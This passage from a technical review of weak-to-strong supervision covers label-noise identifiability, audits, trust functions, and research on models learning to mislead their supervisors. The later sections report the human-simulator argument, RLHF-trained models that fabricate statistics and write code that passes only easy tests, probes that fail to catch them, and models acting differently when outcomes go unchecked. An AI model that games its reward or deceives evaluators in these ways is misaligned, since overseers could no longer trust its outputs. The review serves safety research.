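Trustworthy prior knowledge counts as extra information. If the trainer knows that the student can represent the truth, the misfit result applies and the trained student can never be worse than its supervisor, though the trainer may still not know which supervisor to choose. Weaker knowledge can also help. Let ρ² be the mean square of the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. The gain over supervisor 1 then lies between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ. In the example ρ is 1, so the gain could be anywhere from −1 to 3, but a trainer who knew that ρ was below ½ could be sure that training would help. A pretrained student's own judgments of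 quality can also help if the trainer has grounds for trusting them, but those grounds must come from something other than the weak labels.

### Assumptions that restore identification

Knowing how the supervisors learned can help. Suppose each was trained by least squares on features that the trainer can also compute. The trainer can then recover from their labels every part of the truth that at least one of them could learn, and the rest stays hidden. Li and Cai prove that the trainer can then work out all the gains if no student's output extends into the hidden part. To choose between supervisors, the trainer only needs all the students' outputs to extend into it equally. Nobody has an equation this exact for how a large language model or a person learns.

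A trainer with three or more supervisors could instead assume that each reports a multiple of the truth plus an error, and that each one's error is uncorrelated with the outputs of students trained on the others' labels. The labels then determine everything needed to choose weights except a single number. But the trainer still can't tell whether a student improves on its supervisor, and the second assumption fails if the supervisors share a length bias.

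A third possibility is to assume class-dependent errors. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this assumption standard and notes that it has worked in practice even where error rates may vary from item to item. Even under this assumption, *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out, the noisy labels alone cannot determine both the error rates and the true class probabilities. One common remedy uses anchor points, items that certainly belong to a particular class.

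Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, study when a trainer can recover the error rates for each item separately. One label per item is generally not enough, because different error rates can produce the same share of positive labels. Suppose 70% of the labels for some kind of item are positive. The item may be certainly positive, with 30% of its labels wrong. It may instead be positive with probability 0.7, with labels that are wrong 10% of the time when it is positive and 23.3% of the time when it is negative, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 ≈ 0.7.

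When an item's features leave its true class uncertain, three labels per item are provably both necessary and sufficient to determine the labels' error rates. The three labels must have the same error rates and be independent once the features and the true class are fixed. They must also be informative, which for two classes means that the two error rates do not add up to 1. Even then, the solution does not determine which class is which, so an error rate of 80% cannot be told apart from one of 20% with the class names swapped. The trainer has to rule one out by assumption, for example that fewer than half the labels are wrong.

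When two responses differ greatly in length, the length judge always picks the same one, so its error rate is 0 if that response is better and 1 if the other is. Its labels for such a pair therefore give no information about which response is better, however many times it repeats them.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang also show how other assumptions can replace the extra labels.

- *Neighbours.* If an item and its two nearest neighbours have the same true class and error rates, their three labels can serve as three labels for one item. In measurements that they cite, more than 99% of items met this condition when the features came from a network trained on correct labels, and usually around 80% did with weaker features.
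- *Known groups.* If all items in a group have the same error rates, one informative label per item is enough, provided that the items also have at least as many suitable features as there are classes. A suitable feature is informative about the true class and independent of the other features once that class is fixed.
- *Unknown groups.* With G groups and K classes, the number of suitable features rises to 2GK − 1. The length judge has three groups (first answer much longer, second much longer, neither), so the trainer would need 11.

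These results all require informative labels, so they do not cover the length judge's very unequal pairs. *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* studies a milder case, in which several annotators make errors that only occasionally depend on an item's features. The length judge's rule applies to 40% of the data, which is too much to count as occasional.

### Random audits

When no such assumption is safe, the trainer has to check some labels. A random audit obtains verified labels for n randomly chosen items. If an error affects a share p of all items, the audit misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

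| Share of items affected | Random checks for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

A single example of a systematic error does not reveal the rule behind it. If the error affects 2% of items, the trainer needs 313 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least three examples. Unrelated errors make the rule harder to identify. If they affect a further 18% of labels, the trainer will find about 27 of them in 149 checks and only about three errors that follow the rule, with nothing to distinguish those three from the rest.

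All of the length judge's errors come from its rule, but a random audit may still fail to reveal that rule. The table shows what an audit of 200 labels would find on average for this judge and for the judge with random errors.

| | Judge that follows length | Judge with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among all 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong among the 80 very unequal pairs | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong among the 120 other pairs | 0 | 24 |

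Both judges have an overall error rate of 20%. Splitting the length judge's labels by the difference in length gives error rates of 50% and 0%. This split requires no additional verified labels, but someone has to think to check length.

A trainer without that idea could compare the right and wrong labels on a long list of features. The list must contain length or something closely related to it. Searching many features produces false alarms, but a rule this strong would stand out even among thousands of candidates. If the errors were random, the chance of finding none among 120 ordinary pairs would be 0.8¹²⁰, or about two in a trillion. Weaker rules are much harder to find. A judge that was wrong on 25% of the very unequal pairs and 17% of the others would have nearly the same overall error rate, but with 200 labels the difference between those two rates would be little larger than chance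 variation.

The trainer can also use the same 200 labels to estimate r₁ + r₂. Dropping the labels that the student disputes helps only if this sum exceeds 1. For the student with some length bias, the sum was 1.18. An estimate from 40 wrong and 160 right labels would have a standard error of about 0.08, so 200 labels would be only just enough to show that the sum is above 1.

### Stratified audits

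Stratifying an audit means dividing the items by a suspected feature and choosing how many to check in each group. This is most useful when the suspicious group is small. If very unequal pairs made up 2% of the data, a random audit of 200 would include about four of them. A stratified audit could check 50 very unequal pairs and 150 others. The trainer would then estimate the overall error rate by multiplying each group's error rate by its share of the data and adding the results.

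The trainer's next step depends on the error rate within the group. At a 50% error rate, the length judge's labels on very unequal pairs are worthless, so the trainer should drop them. The student then has to generalize from the other 6,000 pairs to the very unequal ones, unless the trainer pays for verified labels there. The length errors that Burns and colleagues planted would be easier to repair, because an audit of the longest items would show a 100% error rate and the trainer could reverse those labels.

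### Weighting several supervisors

Verified labels can also help a trainer decide how much to rely on each supervisor. With a linear learner, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing the students trained on each supervisor separately. The trainer can therefore train one student per supervisor in advance and use the verified labels only to find the best mix. Li and Cai show that the expected excess in squared error over that best mix is, up to a constant factor,

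σ²d / n.

Here n is the number of randomly chosen verified labels, and σ² is the variance of their noise, since even verified measurements may scatter around the true value. The number of independent differences between the students that remain unresolved is d. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1, and it is smaller if the trainer knows something about how the supervisors learned. The formula assumes that the trainer's starting guess at the truth is off by no more than about the size of the noise. With five supervisors, σ² = 1 and 400 verified labels, the excess is about 0.01. In simulations with d equal to 2, 4 and 8, the excess multiplied by n/σ² was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65, close to the formula's predictions.

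The number of verified labels needed does not depend on how many features the student uses. A trainer who used only verified labels would have to learn the whole truth from them, which takes many more labels if the truth is complex. The weak supervisors lose their advantage once there are enough verified labels. In Li and Cai's Gaussian model, this happens at about σ²(D − d)/R verified labels, where D measures the complexity of the truth and R is the error that remains even with the best mix, excluding error due to the student's own limits. If D = 1,000, d = 4, σ² = 1 and R = 0.1, that is about 10,000 verified labels.

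To find out whether a student improves on its supervisor, the trainer needs a number of labels proportional to σ²/γ², where γ is the size of the gain or loss. Halving γ quadruples the number of labels needed. Checking many supervisors at once doesn't have to take more labels if the supervisors are similar in the relevant ways. In simulations, as the number of supervisors grew from 2 to 256, the labels needed stayed at 100 to 110 for identical supervisors but rose from 175 to 749 for unrelated ones.

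Weighting cannot remove an error that all the supervisors share. If every supervisor's labels depend on length in the same way, every student's output contains the same length term, and mixing the outputs with weights that add up to 1 keeps the whole term. To remove it, the trainer would also have to use the verified labels to fit a correction, and Li and Cai's analysis does not cover weighting combined with a correction.

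Their formula also assumes that random checks reach the places where the supervisors differ. For a group that makes up a share p of the items, the expected excess contains a term pB²(1 − p)ⁿ, where B is the largest value that the truth could take in that group and (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that n random checks all miss it. If p = 2% and B² = 50, the term is 0.98ⁿ, which doesn't fall below 0.05 until n reaches 149. More unlabelled data would not reduce this term. Li and Cai analyse only random checks, so their results don't measure how many fewer checks a stratified audit would need.

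### Neural trust functions

Verified labels may be plentiful for one dataset and unavailable for another. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi try to apply what they learn about a supervisor from the first dataset's labels to the second dataset. Their detector, a neural trust function, works in four steps.

1. The supervisor, a small language model, answers questions with known answers. The researchers record its hidden state, the list of numbers in its last layer, at the final token of each answer.
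2. They train a small network to predict from the hidden state whether the answer was right.
3. The supervisor labels a new dataset, and the network gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
4. They train the student on the labels with the highest scores.

For multiple-choice questions, they trained the network on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and applied it to five other benchmarks. The table shows the results with OLMo2-1B as supervisor. AUC is the probability that a correct label scores higher than an incorrect one, and purity is the share of selected labels that are correct.

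| Benchmark | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 0.920 |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.893 | 0.929 |

The supervisor answered only 43.1% of the test questions correctly, so an average purity of 0.929 is impressive. But the three near-perfect rows may overstate how well the method transfers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report using about 100,000 MMLU training questions, and the public MMLU training file of that size includes questions from older datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If they used this file, the network had probably learned from many of the questions it later scored. SciQ and SocialIQA would then better indicate how it performs on new data.

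When OLMo2-1B supervised OLMo2-13B, selection by trust score raised the student's average accuracy to 80.9%, recovering 95.9% of the improvement that true labels produce. True labels were still better by a small but statistically significant margin. Across all eight pairings of supervisor and student, true labels were significantly better in two, the trust function was in one, and neither was in the other five.

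High purity did not always produce such a good student. On chess puzzles, the trust function for OLMo2-1B had an AUC and a purity of 0.93, but the 13-billion-parameter student reached only 41.5%, compared with 54.5% when trained on true labels. Purity does not measure what the student could have learned from the labels the filter left out.

A trust function needs many more verified labels than an audit does. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor on chess, its AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labelled data must also resemble the new task. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, a trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.556, hardly better than guessing, while one trained on MMLU had an AUC of 0.921.

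Trust functions also favour easy items. With Qwen3-1.7B as supervisor on OMNI-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the easiest level made up 12% of the problems but 57% of those selected, while the hardest level made up 32% of the problems but only 3% of those selected. To test whether easier items explained the gains, Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected chess puzzles at random with the same mix of difficulty as the trust function's selection. This raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 27.0% to 29.7%, compared with 35.4% for the trust function. It lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%, while the trust function raised it to 44.1%. Easier puzzles therefore explain part of the smaller student's gain and none of the larger student's.

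The chess results also show that an official answer can be an imperfect standard. The chess program Stockfish rated some of the moves that the dataset marked as wrong as stronger than the dataset's own answers. Replacing the selected labels marked as wrong, about 5% of the total, with the official answers slightly lowered the accuracy of all four students tested.

A trainer who does not know how many labels to keep can set a cut-off with a small verified sample from the new task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the labels above each possible cut-off,

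observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2k),

where k is the number of verified labels above the cut-off and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate exceeds the limit. On chess, with 3,000 verified labels, δ = 0.1 and a maximum error rate of 10%, they kept 16% of the weak labels, and the actual error rate stayed below 10%. The formula is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance, but they had compared 3,000. After correcting for this, the lowest limit they could guarantee was about 15%, so no cut-off met the target. The limit also applies only to the average. A rule that affects 2% of the selected labels could make every one of them wrong without breaching it.

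The experiments used the natural errors of small models, not a planted rule. How a trust function would handle the length judge, if the judge is a language model, probably depends on the labelled data. If pairs of very unequal length are as common in the labelled data as in the new data, the network could learn that the judge is right on only half of them and give those labels a score of 0.5. Its AUC would then be 0.875 even if it had learned nothing about quality. A trainer who kept the 6,000 highest-scoring labels would have no errors, and one who kept 8,000 would have about 1,000. But if the labelled data contained only pairs of similar length, the judge would be right on all of them, so the network would have no examples of the rule failing and could give the wrong labels high scores.

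## Human supervisors and models more capable than they are

In most of the experiments above, the weak supervisor was a small model and the researchers had the true labels. When people supervise a model more capable than they are, nobody has true labels for the hardest questions. The student may also be unusually good at predicting its supervisors' verdicts, because it learned from human writing.

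### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how such a student could fit its labels perfectly and still mislead the people who supplied them. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look as good as if the diamond were safe.

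If the predictor can predict the video that such a plan produces, its internal state probably contains the information that the diamond is gone. So the trainer adds a second output, the reporter, which reads that internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. To train the reporter, people watch videos of plans they can understand and answer the questions themselves.

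At least two kinds of reporter would match the human answers. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of where the diamond is and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. As long as the people are right, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same training loss. When a plan fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

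Training on wrong labels favours the simulator. A student that predicts the length judge's verdicts has a loss of about 0.01 on every label. A student that gives the better answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93, because its loss is 4.6 on each of the 2,000 wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues write that learning the direct translator in some sense requires "zero systematic error". In practice, the acceptable error rate depends on how many labels the training needs. An error rate well below one in 10,000 does no harm if 10,000 labels are enough to learn the translator, but the rate has to be around one in a billion if learning it takes a billion labels.

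More labels of the same kind do not help tell the two reporters apart, because each new label is another human verdict, and the simulator predicts human verdicts. A new label favors the simulator if the verdict is wrong and favors neither reporter if it is right.

Labels from better-informed people help only up to a point. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the videos truthfully. There might be 100 software weaknesses a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label then counts against a reporter that simulates this observer, but not against one that simulates a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. The second reporter would fit every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

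A trainer could instead look for a property other than the labels that favours the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible, picks one at random and answers as if it were true. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating.

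The argument shows that a human simulator is possible, but not that training will produce one. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reason about the worst case, and treat any consistent scenario in which a method fails as a reason to reject it. They say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. They also consider wrong labels the more tractable part of the problem and suggest several remedies. For instance, a trainer could find the few labels that do most to turn the reporter into a simulator, then recheck or discard them. That might work for a handful of slips, but it would not work for the length judge, because 2,000 wrong labels support the same rule and removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

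### Small models and people as supervisors

Burns and colleagues raise two doubts about their results that concern human supervisors. Future student models may imitate people more easily than they imitate small models, and the students' knowledge may be harder to bring out. A model might have acquired superhuman knowledge through reinforcement learning or by finding patterns that nobody has written down.

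One of their experiments is relevant to the second concern. The newer vision model that learned from AlexNet's labels was pretrained without image labels, yet it did much better than AlexNet. A student can therefore have useful knowledge that its supervisor's labels bring out, even if nobody showed it the answers. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so the result provides little evidence about knowledge that people lack.

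The evidence on imitation is mixed. Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but plain training recovered almost nothing when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict. A student of human supervisors would fall between these cases, since it can predict their verdicts well but not perfectly. The tests with a professor's view in the prompt suggested that human opinion is already prominent in language models.

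A model trained on human text has learned about many kinds of people, and it may be able to predict both what a hurried rater would choose and what an expert would conclude after a week's work. If hurried raters supply the labels, training rewards the model for predicting their choices, including their mistakes. The rating conditions therefore partly determine which errors the model copies.

People and small models may also make different kinds of mistakes. A small model is usually wrong because it lacks knowledge or skill, while a person may be wrong because of tiredness or a three-minute time limit. Mistakes that vary between raters will largely cancel out in training, unlike habits that most raters share. To check their results, Burns and colleagues suggest having people at a third-grade level supervise today's strongest models.

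### Regularities in human verdicts

Human raters share some habits. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long, or in agreement with the user. It also cites a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, that learned to write longer answers of lower quality. One would expect a similar result from the length judge.

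They measured this more exactly in their own study. They asked programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, to decide whether programs written by a language model were correct. The programmers could run tests, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 for each program. The tests were simple and avoided difficult inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore tried to predict the programmers' verdicts with a rule that accepts a program if it passes the two easiest tests in the dataset.

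| Compared with a programmer's verdict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another programmer's verdict | 0.63 |
| Whether the program passes the two easiest tests | 0.59 |
| Whether the program is correct | 0.49 |

Whether a program passed easy tests predicted the verdicts better than whether it worked, and almost as well as a second programmer did. So a student trained on these verdicts would fit them better by learning which programs pass easy tests than by learning which programs work. The human-simulator argument predicts this pattern, although the study involved only ten programmers and one kind of task. A second programmer with the same habits would be poor at detecting these errors, because a program that passes one person's easy tests will probably pass another's.

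### What optimisation adds

Labelling errors matter more when a trainer uses the student to improve another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the trainer then adjusts a language model to give answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a student of the human raters, so it may have learned their errors. The language model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because of those errors.

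Selecting answers by a judge's preference can make a rare error common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong in a way that the judge finds more convincing than any correct answer. The judge rarely sees these errors in a random sample of answers. But if the trainer generates several answers to each question and keeps the one the judge likes best, the trainer will keep a wrong answer of this kind whenever at least one appears. With n answers, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for ten answers, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

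Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. It often includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, if one kind of answer scores Δ higher than all the others, training multiplies its odds by e^(Δ/β). If bad answers score higher by Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, their odds are multiplied by about 148, and their share rises from 1% to 60%. With half the penalty, their share rises to more than 99%.

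An audit of the original answers cannot show how often the judge will be wrong after optimisation. The length judge is wrong on 20% of the original pairs, but a model trained to maximise its approval would learn to write much longer answers, and the judge's verdicts would then be a poor guide to quality. The trainer would also have to audit the new answers using verified labels, because the original judge would approve them.

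According to Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), human oversight is most challenging when it has systematic errors that the model is capable enough to exploit. The paper compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. Let R be the reward that the trainer can measure and R* the true reward. If the model can predict R − R*, training on R may teach it to seek out cases where the difference is large.

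Anthropic asks for methods that use the student's own abilities to build a better reward, R′, that is closer to R*. It proposes testing them in experiments that start from a known R*, so that researchers can measure the improvement. The errors that Burns and colleagues planted would be a natural starting point, but they did not use reinforcement learning in their experiments, and they list robustness to it as an open question. Anthropic planted no errors in its later project with automated researchers.

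### Models that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

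The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model based on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task, and the other used a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chat models. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which model had produced them.

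| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

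The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy then improved, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

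Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe on the model's internal activations. This kind of probe had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on Wen and colleagues' model it was not much better than guessing. One possible reason is that their model did not represent its wrong programs as wrong.

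In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found problems with the question-answering experiments. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model saw them. GPT-4o, given the shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the passage. Neither the model nor its reward model could do much to find the correct answer, so training could reward little except persuasive arguments.

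The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but the fall in accuracy also depended on other parts of the setup.

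The original researchers defend the design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They point out that common training software also shortens inputs, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these choices, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other information to help them.

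The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least for question answering. But the critics did not repeat the human study, so its measurements still stand. People accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, even with the passage in front of them. The critics also did not rerun the programming experiment. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

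The human-simulator argument describes a student more capable than its supervisors, which would have the answer when the judge could not check it. Neither version of the question-answering experiment covers this case. In the original, the model usually had no way to get the answer, and the reward model could not check it. In the corrected version, the model could find the answer, and the reward model had the text to check it against.

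### Easy items and additional supervisors

A trainer could train the student only on items that people can judge reliably, and hope that it applies the same standard to harder ones. Anthropic considers this especially useful when people systematically mislabel hard items, because the student has none of those errors to copy. It would protect against errors caused by difficulty, such as approving a program because its bug is hard to find. Encouragingly, probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions recovered much of the truth on hard ones.

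This method keeps any error that people also make on easy items. It also depends on how the trainer decides which items are easy. If the trainer chooses the ones on which the judge is most confident, they will include the length judge's worst labels. Even perfect labels on easy items do not rule out a human simulator, because it also answers those items correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider training on easy cases as their first strategy and find it insufficient for this reason.

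Another option is to add supervisors who make different errors. A programmer who always tests very large inputs would expose programs that pass only the easy tests, whereas ten more students with the usual habits would mostly approve them. A language model can read quickly and doesn't tire, but it may share human raters' preference for long or confident answers, because models learn from human text and often from human ratings. Models also share many errors with one another, so the panel of nine judges was worth only about two independent votes. No combination of supervisors will expose a mistake about something that none of them understands.

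### Debate, critique and assisted judges

Debate and critique are meant to improve the judge's own verdict. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer. Both can expose errors that the judge would recognise once someone pointed them out. A critic could supply an input that makes a program crash, or show that a quotation does not appear in the passage. With the length judge, a critic could show that the longer answer repeats itself, and the judge might change its verdict.

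Christiano and colleagues suggest that a critic could help even without establishing the truth. If its objections leave the judge unsure, the trainer can drop the item, which avoids penalising the student for a truthful answer.

The judge still decides which argument is better, so debate may not correct errors in how the judge weighs arguments. If people favour a confident tone, both debaters will learn to sound confident, and the more persuasive one may win. According to Wen and colleagues, most research on assisting human judges had not tested the assistance on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues had done so in a 2022 study of critiques.

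Christiano and colleagues argue that debate could fall short even if it worked as intended. Assisted judges learn through explanations and experiments, while the student learns through training. It might be far easier to train a student to predict how proteins fold than to train one that can also explain why. The judges would then not learn some of what the student knows, and a student that simulated the assisted judges would still fit every label. The judges could try to adopt the student's way of representing the world, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to a human concept such as "diamond".

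Trainers could also repeat the process. Anthropic describes methods in which a trainer uses an imperfect reward R to train assistants, which help people produce a better reward R′, and then starts again from R′. If R favours long answers, the assistants may learn to favour them too, and R′ would keep this bias unless some step added outside information. Burns and colleagues tested a simple chain without human judges, in which each model supervised a slightly larger one. With two intermediate models, students of much weaker supervisors did better on chess than when those supervisors trained them directly. The gains on language tasks were small, and there were none on reward modelling, the task closest to learning human preferences.

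### Outcomes that people can check later

Supervisors can sometimes wait for an outcome before they label an answer. For example, they can check whether a forecast came true or whether a program worked once people started to use it. Labels based on outcomes expose errors that raters make when they judge by appearance. If people followed the advice in the longer answers and it failed, the results would reveal the length judge's bias.

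But someone has to measure the outcome, and the measurement can be wrong in the same way each time. In the vault example, the camera may still show a diamond after a thief has stolen the real one. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on adding sensors faster than a capable system finds ways to fool them. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model may recognise situations that could not have appeared in its training data. It might then behave differently on tasks whose outcomes nobody will check.

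Other tasks have no clear outcome. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this is true of much of the AI safety research that developers hope to hand over to AI agents. Many of these tasks lack clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. The agents' work would then contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no agent tried to sabotage it. People could also combine sound results badly and reach an overconfident assessment of safety.

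*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful. It agrees that conceptual research is hard to evaluate, because the main check is people thinking about it. But it proposes automating empirical research first and using that work to test and improve oversight methods before relying on them for conceptual questions. This would help to the extent that people make the same kinds of error when evaluating both. A method that reliably catches programs written to pass easy tests may not catch an argument whose mistake seems natural to its readers.
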